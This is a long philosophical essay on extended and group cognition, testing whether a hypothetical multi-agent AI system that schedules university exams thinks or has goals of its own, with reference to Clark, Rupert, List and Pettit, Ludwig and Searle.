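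Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher also deny that there is a fallacy, but they think the accusation conceals a good question about when thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system. In *Cognitive Spread*, they answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for its semantic activity, which presumably includes whether it gets things right. The timetable system corrects its clashes, but a thermostat also corrects the temperature, so correction alone seems insufficient for responsibility.

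Fred Adams and Aizawa hold that a process is cognitive because of its own nature, not its connections. They admit that psychology has no established account of that nature, but they propose that cognition involves underived content, meaning content that doesn't depend on convention or on an interpreter. The words in Otto's notebook mean something because English speakers use them in certain ways, whereas Inga's thought about the museum needs nobody to interpret it. The Tetris shapes on the screen don't even represent blocks, since they are the blocks the player has to turn. Clark objected that people can reason with imagined Euler circles, overlapping circles that stand for sets, whose meaning is conventional. Adams and Aizawa answer that although convention settles what the circles mean on paper, it doesn't follow that convention gives the mental image its content.

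Adams and Aizawa propose that a cognitive process must involve underived content, but they leave open how much. Their proposal therefore rules out a notebook that thinks on its own, a view nobody holds, but not a single process that runs through both Otto's brain and his notebook. Against such a process they argue empirically that brains handle information differently from cameras, DVD players and other tools, and that, as far as anyone knows, no cognitive process crosses from the brain into the world. *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head* calls this position "contingent intracranialism". Because it is contingent, it doesn't rule out minds in machines.

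This standard has rather odd consequences for the timetable system. If the planner's internal states have only derived content, perhaps because they come from human text, then the planner has no cognition to extend. If they have underived content, the notes file and the calculator still lack it, and they also work differently from the planner. But the workers have as much underived content as the planner does, and they handle information in the same way because they run on the same weights. That makes them better candidates for cognition than the file. However, they would be thinkers in their own right, and exchanging messages with the planner is not enough to make them part of a single thinker.

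### Explaining the same facts with less

Robert Rupert's embedded cognition is a more modest alternative to the extended mind thesis. In a passage quoted in Smart's *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (2017), Rupert agrees that thinking depends very heavily, and in unexpected ways, on outside props and devices. But he denies that they are part of the thinking. On this view, Otto thinks with his brain and looks things up in a notebook, and the planner computes in its own weights and context and uses tools.

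Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external component lowers a person's competence, just as removing part of the brain would. Rupert's embedded view predicts the same drop, so developers can't decide between the two views by removing a tool or a memory file and measuring the effect. Wheeler, who favours the extended view, concedes that the embedded view is the default because it is less controversial, and that defenders of the extended view bear the burden of proof.

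Clark's best cases are thinkers who produce something that then drives their further thinking, as when people write to work out what they think. Language models do this all the time. An instance that writes out a calculation step by step works from its own text, and a planner that rereads its notes does the same over a longer interval. Wheeler objects that such a loop may greatly improve thinking, as a turbocharger makes an engine faster, without itself being thinking, so the thinker may still be only one part of the loop.

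He thinks a better defense of extension would first settle what makes a process cognitive, regardless of location, and then look for where such processes occur. AI researchers can help with this because they study intelligence in general and are less likely to mistake quirks of the brain for essentials. His example is the hypothesis that a suitably organized system for manipulating symbols has what is needed for certain kinds of cognition. If that is right, a neural network together with the written symbols it works with outside itself could be such a system. The planner and its notes file fit this description quite well. But the hypothesis is disputed, and anyone who rejects it has no reason to leave the embedded view.

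Both sides appeal to simplicity. Clark and Chalmers argue that the simpler explanation of Otto's walk leaves out the notebook. An engineer explaining Digital Andy's mistake about the cat has to mention the database, because the error came from the retrieval rather than the model's writing. This seems to favour Rupert, but memory researchers make the same distinction within one person, between information that is missing and information that the person can't retrieve. I don't think simplicity decides the matter for AI systems.

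The embedded view avoids the worry that minds would spread to everything people use. Clark and Chalmers rely on their conditions to prevent this, and for people the conditions work fairly well, since nobody trusts the whole internet as they trust their own memory. But a model's trust depends partly on its instructions. A developer could give the planner a 1,000-page manual, tell it to consult the manual before every decision and train it to accept whatever it finds there. The three crucial conditions would hold, and the planner would count as believing the whole manual, including pages that no instance had ever opened. Only the condition of past endorsement rules this out, and Clark and Chalmers are ready to give up that condition.

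### From an enlarged planner to a group of equals

If the thesis survives these objections, we can credit an individual with more than it does alone, and that individual doesn't have to be human. Smart describes "human-extended machine cognition", in which an AI system is at the centre and people on the internet perform some of the steps in its processing. He doesn't include Amazon's customers, even though its recommendations depend on what they have bought, because he thinks they only make the program's problem easier and are not part of the mechanism that solves it. By the same reasoning, the clerks who typed the enrolment lists are not part of the planner's mind.

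The workers have a stronger claim. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one thinker's mental states shouldn't partly consist of another's, and suggest that a person's beliefs might be embodied in a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator. They require a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. The planner relies on the workers completely and can reach them whenever the scaffold allows it. It doesn't trust their first proposals, which it sends back if the program finds a clash, but once there are no more clashes it accepts the notes without further question. So the enlarged planner might believe that the chemistry exam is on Tuesday morning, even though that entry has never been in the planner's own context. It might also be capable of scheduling the exams, much as a person with pen and paper can multiply large numbers.

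The comparison with pen and paper is weakest where the workers do most of the reasoning. We credit a department head with a well-run exam season without supposing that the staff are part of that person's mind, and the planner may deserve only the same kind of credit. The planner also has a weaker claim than a person to be the centre of the system. Smart calls the move from a human centre to a machine centre a "mental flip", and Digital Andy shows how easily one can flip again, from the model to the App. One could likewise describe the planner as a device that the scaffold uses to divide work. The extended mind thesis gives little help in deciding whether the planner or the scaffold is the individual whose mind extends.

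Suppose there is no planner, and the five workers share the notes file as equals, each reading the others' entries and moving its own exams until no clashes remain. For each worker, the file and the other four workers are resources that it consults and relies on. If the conditions hold, there are five extended individuals made of the same components, each with an equal claim to have produced the finished timetable. If they don't hold, there are five workers using resources outside themselves. Neither case produces a single thinker made up of all five.

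Clark and Chalmers's example of an unusually interdependent couple has the same structure. Each partner's beliefs may do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. Their minds would then overlap, but it doesn't follow that the couple has a mind. The claim that the couple thinks, or that the five workers do, needs a further premise, such as a parity principle for groups, under which a group's process counts as cognitive if it would be cognitive in one person's head.

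## The case that groups have cognition and goals of their own

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) defend a parity principle for groups in *Recognizing group cognition*. Unlike Clark and Chalmers's principle, it doesn't need an individual at the centre, so five equal workers with a shared notes file could satisfy it together.

### One capacity at a time

Adams and Aizawa would first ask what makes any process cognitive. Theiner and colleagues set that question aside and ask about particular capacities, such as whether a group remembers or solves problems. This is practical because psychologists can measure recall or problem-solving time without defining cognition. On this approach, a group can also have one capacity and lack another.

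Theiner and colleagues argue that the coupling-constitution charge doesn't affect their view. Critics of Otto's notebook ask why something that interacts with a thinker should be part of the thinker, but nobody doubts that a committee's members are parts of the committee. The dispute is about whether what the committee does is cognitive. Theiner and colleagues call people who rule this out in advance "demergentists", and say that such people need to explain why cognition is confined to one level of organization. That is a fair demand on someone who thinks that groups, by definition, can't think, but it has little force against Adams and Aizawa, whose claim that cognition stays inside brains is empirical.

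The parity principle may count too many things as cognitive. Adding numbers in the head is cognitive, so on a loose reading a pocket calculator thinks. An ordinary search program that schedules exams would also count, because a person who worked through its steps in their head would be thinking. A defender could restrict the principle to groups whose members think, which would exclude the calculator and the search program. But the timetable system would then qualify only if its instances think. Theiner and colleagues also present group cognition as a case of a broader claim about systems that are larger than a human being but contain one, and the timetable system does not contain a human.

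### Sums and arrangements

The argument also has to show that a capacity belongs to the group and isn't just the sum of what the members can do. Theiner and colleagues test this with the philosopher William Wimsatt's account of aggregativity, which says that a property of a whole merely aggregates the properties of its parts if it meets four conditions. An arch, unlike a load of the same stones, has a property that fails them.

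| Condition | Weight of the load | Weight the arch can carry | The timetable system's ability to remove clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging parts or swapping them for similar ones makes no difference | Met | Fails: the top stone has to be at the top | Fails: two workers can change places, but the writer and the planner can't |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Met | Fails: the arch falls if a stone is missing | Fails: without the checking program, nothing detects clashes between faculties |
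| Dividing the whole and putting it together again makes no difference | Met | Fails: the stones could end up as a heap | Fails: two teams with separate notes would leave clashes between their faculties |
| Parts don't help or hinder each other in ways that affect the property | Met | Fails: the stones hold each other up | Fails: one worker's change can create a clash for another |

Wimsatt calls a property emergent if it doesn't meet all four conditions and so depends on how the parts are organized. This kind of emergence isn't mysterious, because an engineer can explain the arch completely from its stones and their arrangement. Wimsatt thought very few properties meet all four conditions. The timetable system's ability is emergent, but so is a car engine's ability to turn a wheel. Aggregativity can show that an ability belongs to the whole arrangement, but the parity principle is needed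 to show that it is cognitive.

### Paths, colours and guesses

People crossing open ground tend to follow trails that others have worn, which makes the trails clearer. *Collective Behavior* (Goldstone and Gureckis, 2009) describes a computer model in which each walker compromises between heading straight for a destination and going where the ground is easiest. Every step makes a patch of ground easier to walk on, and the effect fades with time. When walkers respond strongly to trails and unused trails fade quickly, the paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the destinations. If trails hardly fade, the group gets stuck with the straight lines that the first walkers made.

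A group can connect three destinations with less total path if each trip is slightly longer. When the destinations are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 100 metres, straight paths between them total 300 metres, whereas three paths that meet in the middle total only 173. Each trip is then 115 metres instead of 100. In 2006, Goldstone and two colleagues tested people on a virtual landscape where moving to a spot cost less the more often others had been there. The paths bent away from straight lines towards the shortest network, although the participants only had to reach their own destinations.

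This is good evidence that a group can find an efficient arrangement that no member is looking for. It is weaker evidence of thinking, because a soap film stretched between pins also settles into a short network. Goldstone and Gureckis make a similar argument about foraging. When experimenters dropped food at the two ends of a fish tank in a ratio of 2 to 1 or 5 to 1, the fish soon divided themselves in roughly that ratio, before many of them had caught anything. A single fish can't do this, since it can only be in one place at a time, and Goldstone and Gureckis say that the group can literally solve problems. But dividing between two places is by definition something only a group can do, just as only a group of stones can form a heap, and that doesn't make it a mental property.

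Network colouring is much closer to the timetable problem. *Networked Games* (Kearns, 2017) describes experiments in which about 36 people at linked computers each chose a colour for one point in a network. Each person saw only their own colour and the colours of the points linked to theirs, and earned money only if their colour differed from all the linked ones when time ran out. If the points are exams, the links join exams that share a student, and the colours are time slots, a complete solution is a timetable without clashes. The five equal workers would be playing this game with many points each.

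Kearns, Suri and Montfort found in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks* that people had more trouble solving the coloring problem on networks that grow by preferential attachment, where new points tend to link to points that already have many links, than on networks built on a ring. According to *Cooperative Coloring*, a short account of the study, seeing the whole network made people faster on the ring-based networks but slower on the preferential-attachment networks. These results fit the argument about organization, since the group's ability depends on who is connected to whom.

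It also depends on how the members decide. *Cooperative Coloring* reports that when people were not doing the colouring, the order of difficulty reversed and the rings became the harder networks. So an arrangement that suits people may not suit copies of a language model. The designer of the timetable system would have to test whether showing every worker the whole timetable helps or hinders them.

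In the group guessing game, a server picks a number from 51 to 100, and each player enters a guess from 0 to 50 without talking to the others. The guesses have to add up to the server's number. After each round, all players get the same feedback, which is either just whether the sum was too high or too low, or also by how much. Roberts and Goldstone (2009), in *Adaptive Group Coordination*, tested 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games of up to 15 rounds.

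In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) report that groups of two or three solved a guessing game in an average of 4.31 rounds when told their exact distance from the target, and 6.78 when told only the direction. Groups of ten or more needed 11.05 and 11.95 rounds, respectively. The larger groups overshot more because many players corrected the same error at once. Groups of every size improved with practice. In the large groups, players became more consistent from round to round, with some adjusting their guesses and others holding still, although nobody had assigned these roles. Groups whose members differed more in this way solved the problem faster. In *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (2024), Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues compare such roles to the preparation stations in a kitchen.

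The game isn't evidence that groups can do something too difficult for an individual. One person searching the same range by halving it would need 4.64 rounds on average with directional feedback, fewer than any size of group did. No player can win alone, but only because the rules stop each guess at 50. What the game does show is a group getting better at a task by changing how its members work together. (Researchers have since tried the game on language models.)

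Simple rules for individuals can also explain much of the result. Roberts and Goldstone simulated players who adjust by the same amount until the feedback changes direction, and then by smaller amounts. These players took about as many rounds as the students did. Goldstone and Gureckis can accept this, because they think individuals and their interactions may explain everything a group does. But they deny that we can do without concepts for the group. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents move only if fewer than, say, 30% of their neighbours are like them, and the neighbourhoods still become sharply divided. We can't describe that result without the concept of segregation, which isn't a property of any single agent. Kirk Ludwig and Robert Rupert reply, in different ways, that using such concepts doesn't commit us to group minds.

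Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, offer a more positive reason to speak of minds, arguing that the same models describe processes within a person and between people. In one model, options suppress each other until only the most attractive is left. In another, evidence accumulates until there is enough for a decision. Goldstone and Gureckis describe a swarm of bees choosing a nest in a similar way. Scouts dance longer for better sites and so recruit more scouts to them, without any bee having to compare the sites. The similarity is a real discovery if it predicts how groups behave. But the mathematics of accumulating evidence also describes how a gambler's money rises and falls until it runs out or reaches a target. Nobody thinks the money is making a decision, so fitting the model is not enough to show that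 a group makes one.

### Knowing who knows what

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the idea of transactive memory to describe how groups divide the work of remembering. In a couple, for example, one partner might keep track of birthdays and the other of bills, and each knows what to ask the other about. Such a system consists of what the individuals remember, their knowledge of who knows what, and the exchanges by which they store and retrieve information.

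Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested this in 1991 with 118 people in dating relationships, pairing some with their own partner and others with someone else's. The pairs studied material together without communicating, and each person then recalled it alone. Between them, real couples remembered more than the new pairs. But when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the real couples did worse than the new pairs, presumably because the assignment conflicted with how they already divided up what to remember.

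This is probably the best evidence for the organizational part of the argument, because changing who was responsible for what changed how much the same kind of pair remembered. It is less clear that the couple has a memory of its own. Each item was in somebody's head and the experimenters pooled the answers, so two individual memories, along with each partner's good guesses about what the other would remember, could also explain the result.

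The timetable system has some features of a transactive memory. The planner knows which worker has which enrolment lists and can send a question about chemistry students to the right one. To count as a transactive memory in Wegner's sense, the system would also need workers that use such knowledge, for example by leaving a detail to another worker they know will store it. As described, the workers only do the jobs they receive.

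### Judgements that most members reject

Even if groups remember and solve problems, they might not have goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit approach this question through a problem with voting. Suppose a university board will publish a timetable if and only if no student has two exams at once and every exam has a big enough room. Its three members disagree.

| | No student has two exams at once | Every room is large enough | Publish |
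|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member is consistent, the majority contradicts itself by accepting both reasons for publishing and rejecting publication. This is the discursive dilemma, and List and Pettit proved that it isn't limited to majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can allow every consistent combination of individual views, treat all members alike, decide each question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produce complete and consistent results.

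The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and drawing the conclusion from the results. It then publishes the timetable even though two of its three members oppose it. With a third requirement, such as that no exam falls on a public holiday, the board can publish a timetable that all three members would reject. This happens if each member thinks a different requirement fails, because every requirement then passes by two votes to one.

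List and Pettit conclude that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold positions that its members don't hold. The example with three requirements comes close to what Blomberg was looking for, since no board member holds the board's conclusion. But a spreadsheet could count the votes and produce the same conclusion. The dilemma shows that a group's official judgement can differ from its members' judgements, and more evidence is needed to show that the official judgement is a belief. List and Pettit would look at whether the board then acts on it.

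The timetable system doesn't currently face the dilemma, because its workers handle different faculties and never vote. It would face the dilemma if three instances reviewed the finished timetable, each formed its own view of the rooms and clashes, and a rule combined their views. The instances would also have to disagree, and copies of one model with the same context may rarely do so.

### Agents that our theories need

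Building on his work with Pettit, List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on its environment on that basis (summarized in Fourie 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). The definition doesn't specify what an agent is made of, and List allows for agents in biological, social and electronic "hardware". A group can be an agent without its members sharing any beliefs or desires.

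List and Pettit's example of a very simple agent is a small robot that moves among cylinders and sets upright any that have fallen over. The timetable system is similar. The notes file and the clash reports represent the state of the timetable, the planner keeps sending clashes back until none are left, and the workers change the notes. If the robot is an agent, the system seems to be one too, at least while it runs. One could object that only the planner has the goal, because the goal is in its prompt. For the goal to be the system's own, it should be built into how the whole system works, for example through a rule in the scaffold that restarts the workers after every clash report, whatever the planner's prompt says.

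List also argues that group agents are real. As Fourie describes this realist claim, social scientists' theories represent firms, courts and states as agents with goals, and couldn't otherwise make sense of what these groups do. We generally believe in the things our best theories need, so we should believe in these agents. Much depends on whether explaining a group's behavior really requires goals. An economist can't follow every conversation in a large firm, but an engineer can read every message in the timetable system and may never need to mention the system's goals. With 10,000 agents, nobody could read all the messages, and an explanation by goals might be the only practical one. It doesn't obviously follow that the group agent is real in the larger system and only a convenient description in the smaller one.

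Peter French argued that a company's organization chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. A scaffold does something similar with the acts of AI instances. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objected to French's argument that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. As Fourie explains, Velasquez holds that only individuals have intentions in the full sense, because only they have conscious minds, and that we speak of groups merely as if they had intentions. But if AI instances have no conscious minds, we speak of them that way too, and Velasquez's objection gives us no reason to ascribe intentions to the instances rather than to the collective.

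### Agency as successful prediction

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond turn the idea that we need group agents to explain behaviour into a mathematical test. They are concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals that none of them has. In their account, a group is an agent if a simpler model that replaces the group with one goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does. The model must also predict correctly under interventions, such as changing what a member wants or how the world responds.

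They start from a detailed causal model of the members and a simpler model of the supposed group agent. A function τ translates events in the detailed model into events in the simpler one, and a function ω does the same for interventions. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P_detailed(τ(V); y) = P_simple(V*; ω(y)),

where V and V* are the variables of the two models. In words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the detailed model and then translates the outcome, or translates the intervention and then runs the simpler model. Within a model, an agent is something that chooses the policy with the highest expected utility whatever the rest of the model is like. Anything at all counts as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, so the interesting agents are those whose policy changes when circumstances do.

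Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor-critic method, a common way to train AI systems by reward. The actor's goal is to choose actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic's goal is to predict the reward accurately. Neither has the goal of getting the reward, but the pair behaves as though it did. Suppose action A brings a reward of 3 and action B a reward of 5. The critic learns these values and the actor chooses B. If the reward for A then rises to 8, the critic learns the new value and the actor switches to A. A model that treats the pair as a single agent seeking the reward predicts both choices, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that such a model is a valid abstraction of the pair. But if the critic is frozen before the reward changes, the actor keeps choosing B, while the single-agent model wrongly predicts a switch to A.

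They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes, and they care about both their own country's pollution and the world total. Jørgensen and colleagues then changed how much citizens want to pollute, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. If a country's pollution is q and the world total is Q, the country's utility in the simpler model is

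U = Aq − Bq² − DQ².

Since Q includes q, the best choice for the country is q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q. A neural network learned how changes in the citizens' preferences should alter the countries' utilities. The baseline always predicted the outcome that would occur if preferences did not change.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
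| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method chooses the level with the greatest total benefit and charges citizens for the effect of their votes on others, which makes it best to vote honestly. The random dictator method lets one citizen, drawn by lot, decide for everyone. The countries behave like agents under the first two methods in the table, so the way a group combines its members' preferences can determine whether it looks like an agent. The random dictator result may mean that there is no stable agent to find, or only that the neural network didn't learn the right translation.

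The best result in the table also shows how this account differs from that of Theiner and colleagues. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, a country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, and a sum is aggregative, like the weight of a load of stones. A group can therefore be a nearly perfect agent by the standard of prediction even if its goal is just the sum of its members' goals. Conversely, the walkers' trails depend heavily on organization, but this doesn't imply that a model with one goal-directed agent would predict how they respond to every intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues say they don't mean to capture everything in the philosophical concept of agency. They treat the group as a black box and leave open whether it represents anything. Both List's definition and the agent claim require that it does.

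The timetable system is an agent in this sense only if the rule it follows changes when something changes what the rule achieves. Producing different timetables for different enrolments isn't enough, because a fixed rule can do that. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group whose members all have fixed policies can be an agent only in the trivial sense. Suppose the university decides that two exams on one day are as bad as a clash, and tells nobody. If the planner reads the students' complaints and gets the workers to spread the exams out, a model with one agent that wants usable timetables predicts the change. If the system carries on as before until an engineer rewrites the planner's prompt, the model makes the right prediction only if its agent includes the engineer.

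## The case that groups solve problems without being thinkers

Kirk Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* (2015), accepts that teams solve problems, including some that no member could solve alone, but denies that this is a reason to think a team has thoughts besides those of its members. "The team solved the problem" has the same grammar as "Anna solved the problem", and Anna can't solve a problem without thinking, but Ludwig argues that the shared grammar is misleading. He holds that group-level cognition would require the group itself to have states that represent something without an outside interpreter. Though he doesn't claim that this is impossible, he argues that the examples Theiner and colleagues rely on, such as the worn trails and the colouring experiments, don't show that any actual group has such states.

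### One lifting, several lifters

"We lifted a piano" can mean that each of us lifted a piano, perhaps on different days, or that we lifted one together. Ludwig analyses both meanings in terms of events and the agents who bring them about. With ∀ for "every", ∃ for "there is" and e for an event, they are

separately: (∀x among us)(∃e)(x is an agent of e, and e is a piano's going up)

together: (∃e)(∀x among us)(x is an agent of e, and e is a piano's going up).

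"We lifted a piano" has two readings, which differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". If we lifted pianos separately, then for every one of us there is an event of lifting. If we lifted one together, then there is a single event in which every one of us is an agent. The group itself is not an agent in either case. If it were, a duet would require a third singer, made up of the other two, with intentions of its own.

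When people lift a piano together, each person only has to help make it go up, and nobody has to be able to lift it alone. The same holds when people do different things, as in an orchestra. "We solved it" therefore means only that there was one solution and each of us contributed to it. Ludwig adds that, because people solve problems on purpose, the members must intend to solve the problem together, according to a plan they share.

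He then turns to the colouring experiments, where Theiner and colleagues point out that an individual who solved such a problem would need to plan and backtrack. Ludwig takes them to be arguing that if an individual would need a certain property to do what a group did, the group has that property. This inference is invalid. An individual who lifted a piano would need enormous muscles, but four people who lift one together don't form a being with enormous muscles.

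The piano example shows that the form of argument is bad, but the conclusion may still be true, and a defender could find a better argument for it. Ludwig has another example that is hard to answer. The members of a firm may each draw up a complete design on their own and enter the best one in a competition. "We solved the design problem" is then true, yet even defenders of group cognition don't see a group mind at work. So the truth of such sentences doesn't show that a group thinks.

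In Ludwig's view, walkers who wear an efficient network of trails don't solve a problem, because none of them is trying to. Whatever paths they made, one could think of some goal those paths would serve. Someone who finds a treasure chest by chance on a walk hasn't solved the problem of how to pay off the mortgage. If a university's planners had arranged the lawns so that walkers would wear short paths, the planners would have solved the problem, using the walkers to do it.

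### What has to match

Ludwig also attacks the parity principle for groups, by asking what would make a process in one person's head the same as the group's.

If the principle requires only that the same inputs lead to the same outputs, groups pass easily, but the principle then assumes behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of how one behaves or would behave. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the standard counterexample. Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly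 to anything, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

A similar table could list a finished timetable for every possible set of enrolments. If each of the 9,000 students takes any five of the 300 courses, each has about 20 billion options, and the number of entries in the table would have more than 92,000 digits. Nobody could build such a table, but it would give the same timetables as a perfect scheduler, even though looking up an entry isn't working out a timetable. Block grants that his machine has the *capacity* to respond sensibly, so it has a capability in the outcome sense but not in the cognitive sense.

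His argument rules out only some ways of producing the behaviour, and it doesn't require machines to think as humans do. He allows that Martians with very different internal processes could be intelligent, and that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whoever built it.

The principle might instead require the inner process to match the group's. In the colouring experiments, each person looks at the neighbouring colours and changes their own until everyone settles. A person working alone on a ring with an even number of points would see the whole ring and alternate two colours. To apply the principle, we would have to imagine the group's process in that person's head, perhaps as dozens of little agents watching each other. Ludwig doesn't see why that would be thinking, since the person might not even have the problem in mind.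 Imagining the process in a head doesn't by itself help us decide whether it is cognitive. If we already knew that it was a sequence of thoughts that followed norms of reasoning, we would call it cognitive wherever it took place.

This seems right about the principle, but two systems can match in more than their inputs and outputs without matching in every detail. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, which many different mechanisms could fill. Ludwig doesn't reject functionalism, but he replies that Theiner and colleagues never showed that a worked-out psychological model fits both individuals and groups. Goldstone and Theiner did this two years later, with their models of competing options and accumulating evidence. After that, the dispute is more about whether a model that fits both cases captures what makes a process cognitive.

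### Three lifetimes and one solution

Theiner and colleagues also rely on the fact that groups can solve problems that none of their members can. Ludwig imagines someone who spends a lifetime on a problem and solves part of it. A second person spends another lifetime on it, and a third finishes. None of them could have done it alone, so "they solved it" is true. But the three were never alive at the same time, and at any moment the only thinking was in one person's head. A group can therefore have an ability that no member has without thinking as a group.

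A defender could reply that a cognitive process can be spread over time, as when a mathematician returns to a proof after ten years. But the mathematician is there throughout, and it is unclear what fills that role in the relay. A scaffold that passes a long task from one model instance to the next through a notes file reproduces Ludwig's case almost exactly.

Ludwig uses the same reasoning for groups with a shared memory. If the members of a team each know some of the steps in assembling a radio, and know whom to ask about the others, we may say that the team knows how to assemble it. But the members' separate skills and the way they prompt each other fully explain the result, so Ludwig considers any further knowledge on the team's part redundant. If no member has the whole solution in mind, the solution is spread across the members, as the design of a house is spread across the blueprints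 for its floors.

Ludwig concedes that groups have capacities their members lack, if "the group has the capacity" only means that the members can bring about the result by working together. He calls this thesis trivial and uninteresting. It is much the same as the outcome claim about the timetable system, which would matter to a university that needs a timetable. But it doesn't support the process claim or the agent claim.

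### Whether a group's beliefs are beliefs

In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, Rupert (2019) asks whether the states of groups belong to the same natural kind as human mental states, where a natural kind is a category that the sciences need in order to explain things. "Belief" might cover one thing in people and another in groups, just as "jade" covers two different minerals. Rupert sets aside how people ordinarily talk, so his case doesn't depend on Ludwig's analysis of sentences.

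As evidence that two things are of one kind, Rupert looks for a good model of one that scientists can adjust to fit the other. His example is the pendulum. If x is its distance from rest, its acceleration for small swings is

x″ = −ω²x,

where ω depends on the pendulum. Adding a term for friction and another for an outside push gives

x″ = −ω²x − cx′ + F(t).

The extended equation fits many other physical systems, which is good evidence that they all belong to one kind, harmonic oscillators. If researchers could similarly adjust the best models of human thinking to fit groups, that would be evidence that groups think.

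Goldstone and Theiner's models seem like a start, but Rupert doubts that such similarities between group and human cognition go deep enough. Cognitive scientists have described human processing in great detail, and groups share few of those details. For instance, some researchers think the motor system uses a copy of each outgoing command to predict where a limb will land, in time to correct the movement. Rupert admits that demanding a match in every detail would be chauvinistic, so he looks for a broader kind that might include human and group cognition as different species.

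He proposes that a cognitive system is a lasting set of mechanisms that work together in many overlapping combinations to produce many kinds of intelligent behaviour. To identify the set, one takes each combination of mechanisms, divides it in two and asks how likely one part is to contribute to a kind of behaviour when the other does. Four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour give 50 such probabilities. The mechanisms that appear most often in the combinations with high probabilities make up the system. In people, a mechanism for detecting edges would appear in many of these combinations because it contributes to so much of what we do, while a special-purpose tool would appear in few.

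Rupert treats the measure as only a necessary condition for being a thinker, since some biological or chemical systems might also meet it. Many groups have lasting parts that cooperate, so they could meet it without being thinkers. He also points out that most groups aren't flexible. A court decides cases and a navigation team pilots a ship, but neither does much else as a group, though the members can do far more. A whole person, by contrast, is more flexible than any of their individual mechanisms.

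The timetable system has the same limitation as the court. It only schedules exams, whereas any of its instances could write a poem if someone asked. However, the limitation comes from how the engineers built the scaffold, and a general-purpose system might take on any task its instances could. Rupert's point about flexibility would then be much weaker.

He also replies to List's argument that we should believe in group agents because our best social-scientific theories need them. List is a functionalist, so he holds that a state is a belief because of its place in a large network that includes perception, memory, fear and inference. A model of a firm as pursuing profit matches only a small piece of that network. The model's success shows that something about the firm explains its behavior, but not that the firm has beliefs of the kind people have.

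Rupert's other objection concerns an appeal court that upholds a conviction although none of its judges believes the defendant is guilty. One judge may want to follow precedent, while another may fear a riot if the defendant goes free. These reasons explain the votes, and the votes explain the decision, so ascribing a belief to the court itself would add nothing to the explanation. List and Pettit compare this with the case of individual people, whom we still credit with beliefs even though neurons produce their behavior. Rupert answers that neural states and beliefs are different kinds of thing, whereas a group's beliefs are supposed to be the same kind of thing as its members' beliefs. The dispute is then about how many beliefs there are, and Rupert prefers the explanation that requires fewer.

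This is convincing for a court of nine judges whose reasons are known. It is less convincing for a collective so large that nobody can trace how the members' states produced the outcome, although those states may still be enough to explain it. Rupert calls the prospects for group cognition dim but leaves the matter to further research.

### The room and the stadium

Goldstone and Theiner argue that smart people can be the interacting parts of smart groups, so a group can still have a role when its members are clever. Goldstone, Roberts and Gureckis (2008), in *Emergent processes in group behavior*, similarly compare people in groups with neurons, which together form thoughts that no neuron could grasp. The comparison shows that a whole can think even if its parts can't, but it doesn't show which wholes think.

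The best-known dispute about this concerns a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and receives questions in Chinese, which he can't read. By following rules written in English for matching symbols by their shapes, he returns answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

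Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders might say that a subsystem in him would understand it. Searle objects that this subsystem would know only which squiggle follows which, and that the reply assumes without argument that the system understands.

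Both sides move too quickly between parts and wholes. Searle's failure to understand doesn't prove that nothing inside him understands, since people often lack properties that their parts have. A person doesn't pump blood, for example, though their heart does. Nor do good answers prove that the system understands, because Block's table could give them too. The National Humanities Center's *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (2009) argues against Searle by appealing to emergence and to Clark's idea of an extended cognitive system. But an arch's strength is also emergent, so emergence alone isn't enough for understanding.

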